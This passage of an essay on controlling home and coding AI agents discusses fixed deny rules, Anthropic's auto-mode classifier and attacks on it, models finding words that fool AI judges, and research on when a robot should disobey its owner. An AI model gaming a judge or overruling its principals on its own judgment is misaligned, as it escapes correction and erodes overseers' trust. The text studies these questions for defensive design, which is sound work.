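A fixed prohibition, such as never opening the tool shed for a babysitter, applies whatever the agent has learned, so it works even if the owner mistakenly approves every such request. Similarly, if a developer tells Hedwig never to write to a certain folder, the program enforces the rule itself and does not rely on the language model to follow it.

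Such rules are harder to write correctly than one might expect. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, examined five public access policies that each have a written description and a set of formal rules. One of the researchers and three language models read only the descriptions and turned any prohibitions they found into deny rules. A program then checked each deny rule against every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy, to see whether it blocked any that the formal rules allowed.

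Of the researcher's 23 rules that faithfully copied an explicit restriction, 16 (70%) blocked something the policy allowed. Between 50% and 66% of the language models' faithful rules did the same. The explicit restrictions all came from two of the five policies. If an administrator had switched on any one set of rules without checking it, between 16% and 78% of the requests that those two policies allow would have been blocked, depending on the set.

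Most of the failures came from the word "only". In one description, only members of the sales department can send, view or search invoices. A natural deny rule blocks everyone outside sales, but another rule elsewhere in the policy lets auditors read invoices. The restriction was meant for its own part of the document, while a permission in any part is enough to allow a request. Other rules in the policy allowed 97% of the requests that the deny rules wrongly blocked. The same could happen at home if an owner who was thinking about the night wrote "only parents can unlock the front door" and so locked the babysitter in during the afternoon.

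Twelve of the language models' 113 rules had the opposite fault and blocked nothing. One restricted "registered private receivers", but every private receiver in the system was unregistered. An owner with a rule like this would wrongly believe they were protected.

The researchers recommend checking every rule against all possible requests before using it. This took about a tenth of a second for all five policies, and the rules that passed blocked nothing that the policies allowed. Checking only a sample is less safe, because a rule that wrongly blocks 400 out of 600,000 requests has about an even chance of passing a test on 1,000 of them. The study covers few policies and treats the formal rules as correct by definition, although in a real organisation the formal rule might be a mistake that the written restriction gets right.

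A household has no complete formal policy to check against, but it could run a new rule over the old log and show the owner every request the rule would have blocked. If a blocked request surprises the owner, either the rule or the earlier decision was wrong, and the owner can say which.

Even a correct prohibition prevents errors only in the cases it names. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati state this as a lemma. The agent's answers to all other requests are unchanged, so the rate of wrong permits among those requests stays the same. Broader rules cover more cases but are more likely to block something legitimate. When the researchers removed one condition from explicit restrictions that had passed the check, 14 of the 21 broader versions failed.

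The categories in a rule may also be too coarse. In the simulated day that Yan designed, the agent had to spend money, send information and delete things to do its job, but it also did each of these when nobody had asked. A rule of "never" would have blocked necessary work and "allow" would have let the excessive actions through, which helps explain why most people chose "ask". Reading private data was the only category in which the agent's actions were always excessive.

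### A check that doesn't learn from the owner

The classifier behind auto mode in Claude Code is the clearest example of an independent check, because it judges each command without having learned from that user's approvals. In Anthropic's experiment, it caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 of these commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that it let through, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the total only to 89.6%. The classifier also did equally well no matter how long a session had lasted.

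This remedies both habit and bias, as long as the check does not share them. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier interferes with harmless ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A check can make its own errors, especially if somebody is trying to get past it. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen it, and its miss rate on the full set fell from 12% to 7%. *Checking the Checkers* describes a similar problem in training, where models discover words that make an AI judge accept wrong answers. Retraining the judge on the known words cut the average number of wrong acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42, but a new search found other words that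 fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. An agent that earns its reward from a check is also rewarded for finding such gaps, so its developer has to keep testing the check.

An independent check is also much less useful for decisions that depend on what this owner wants, such as the one about the grandmother's evening visits.

### When should the agent overrule its owner?

So far the agent has decided while the owner was away. It is harder to say what it should do when the owner gives a direct order that seems to be a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that does not know what its owner wants, but can learn from the owner's repeated orders and choose whether to follow each one. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more value the robot produces this way, on average, than by always obeying.

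Milli and colleagues prove that if the owner sometimes chooses badly, the best possible robot produces more value than an obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying. If the owner is right about the shed nine times in ten, and a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, obeying every order earns 0.9 on average, while a robot that has learned what the owner wants earns 1. The more mistakes the owner makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn, because each order is weaker evidence of what the owner wants.

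These results hold only if the robot's model of the owner is right. In simulations, the robot chose among ten actions and had to learn how much the owner cared about ten features. If the model lacked some of the features the owner cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, a robot that doesn't know about the dangerous dog mistakes the owner's correct refusals for slips. If the dog is loose on one afternoon in five, the robot's autonomy advantage is −0.2.

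Extra features did much less harm. A robot that also considered irrelevant facts was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still outperformed a blindly obedient one. This is a good reason to give an agent more information about each case than it seems to need, although more detail also lets it learn a bias more precisely.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of its owner's preferences is missing something. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulations, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen only that order. If the model is adequate, the answer should nearly always be yes, because some set of preferences will usually justify a single order. But suppose three options score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the features the robot knows about. The middle option can't be the single best, whatever weights the owner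 gives those features, so an owner who chooses it must care about something else. If too many orders fail the check, the robot keeps obeying.

In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. But the test can't help a lock agent. There are only two answers, and some set of preferences can always justify either one, so no order would reveal that the dog is missing from the agent's features.

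The robot also assumes that the owner's mistakes are random, so it can learn to overrule occasional mistakes but not a consistent bias. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### The objection from paternalism

Even an agent with an accurate model might not be entitled to overrule its owner. A competent adult has the right to make unwise decisions about their own house, and an agent that corrects those decisions for the owner's own good treats the owner like a child. Such an agent could also become hard to challenge, because it could count every protest as another mistake.

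One reply is that correcting a slip does not go against the owner's will. If someone who wants the garage opened says "open the shed", a helpful friend asks whether they meant the garage. Horter and colleagues cite research in which people, in some circumstances, preferred a machine to follow what they meant rather than what they literally said. This reply covers slips, but not an owner who means exactly what they say.

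The paternalism objection also does not apply when the owner's mistake harms somebody else. An owner who orders the door to stay locked all afternoon also restricts the babysitter's freedom to leave. Refusing that order protects the babysitter, so it is not paternalism towards the owner. It also matters whether the person giving the order has the authority to give it. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

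The most practical answer is for the agent to object but leave the final decision to its owner. When auto mode blocks a command, Claude usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. ARIEL gives its owner similar control by letting them trace each decision to the earlier judgement behind it, so an owner who disagrees can see what to correct.

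An agent learns more from a confirmation when the owner reads the question carefully. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that an order is a slip, and that the owner would confirm a genuine order 98% of the time. If the owner would confirm a slip only 10% of the time, a confirmation lowers the chance of a slip to 29%. If the owner would confirm a slip 86.4% of the time, as often as the testers approved dangerous commands, the chance falls only to 78%. The agent would probably learn more by having the owner name the door they want opened than by showing another "yes" button.

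A 29% chance of a mistake may be acceptable for opening a shed but not for sending a company's secrets to a public website. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve that kind of leak, even when the user asks for it. Users can still go ahead, but only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. A home access system can give its owner the same freedom by using a lock that also opens with an ordinary key.
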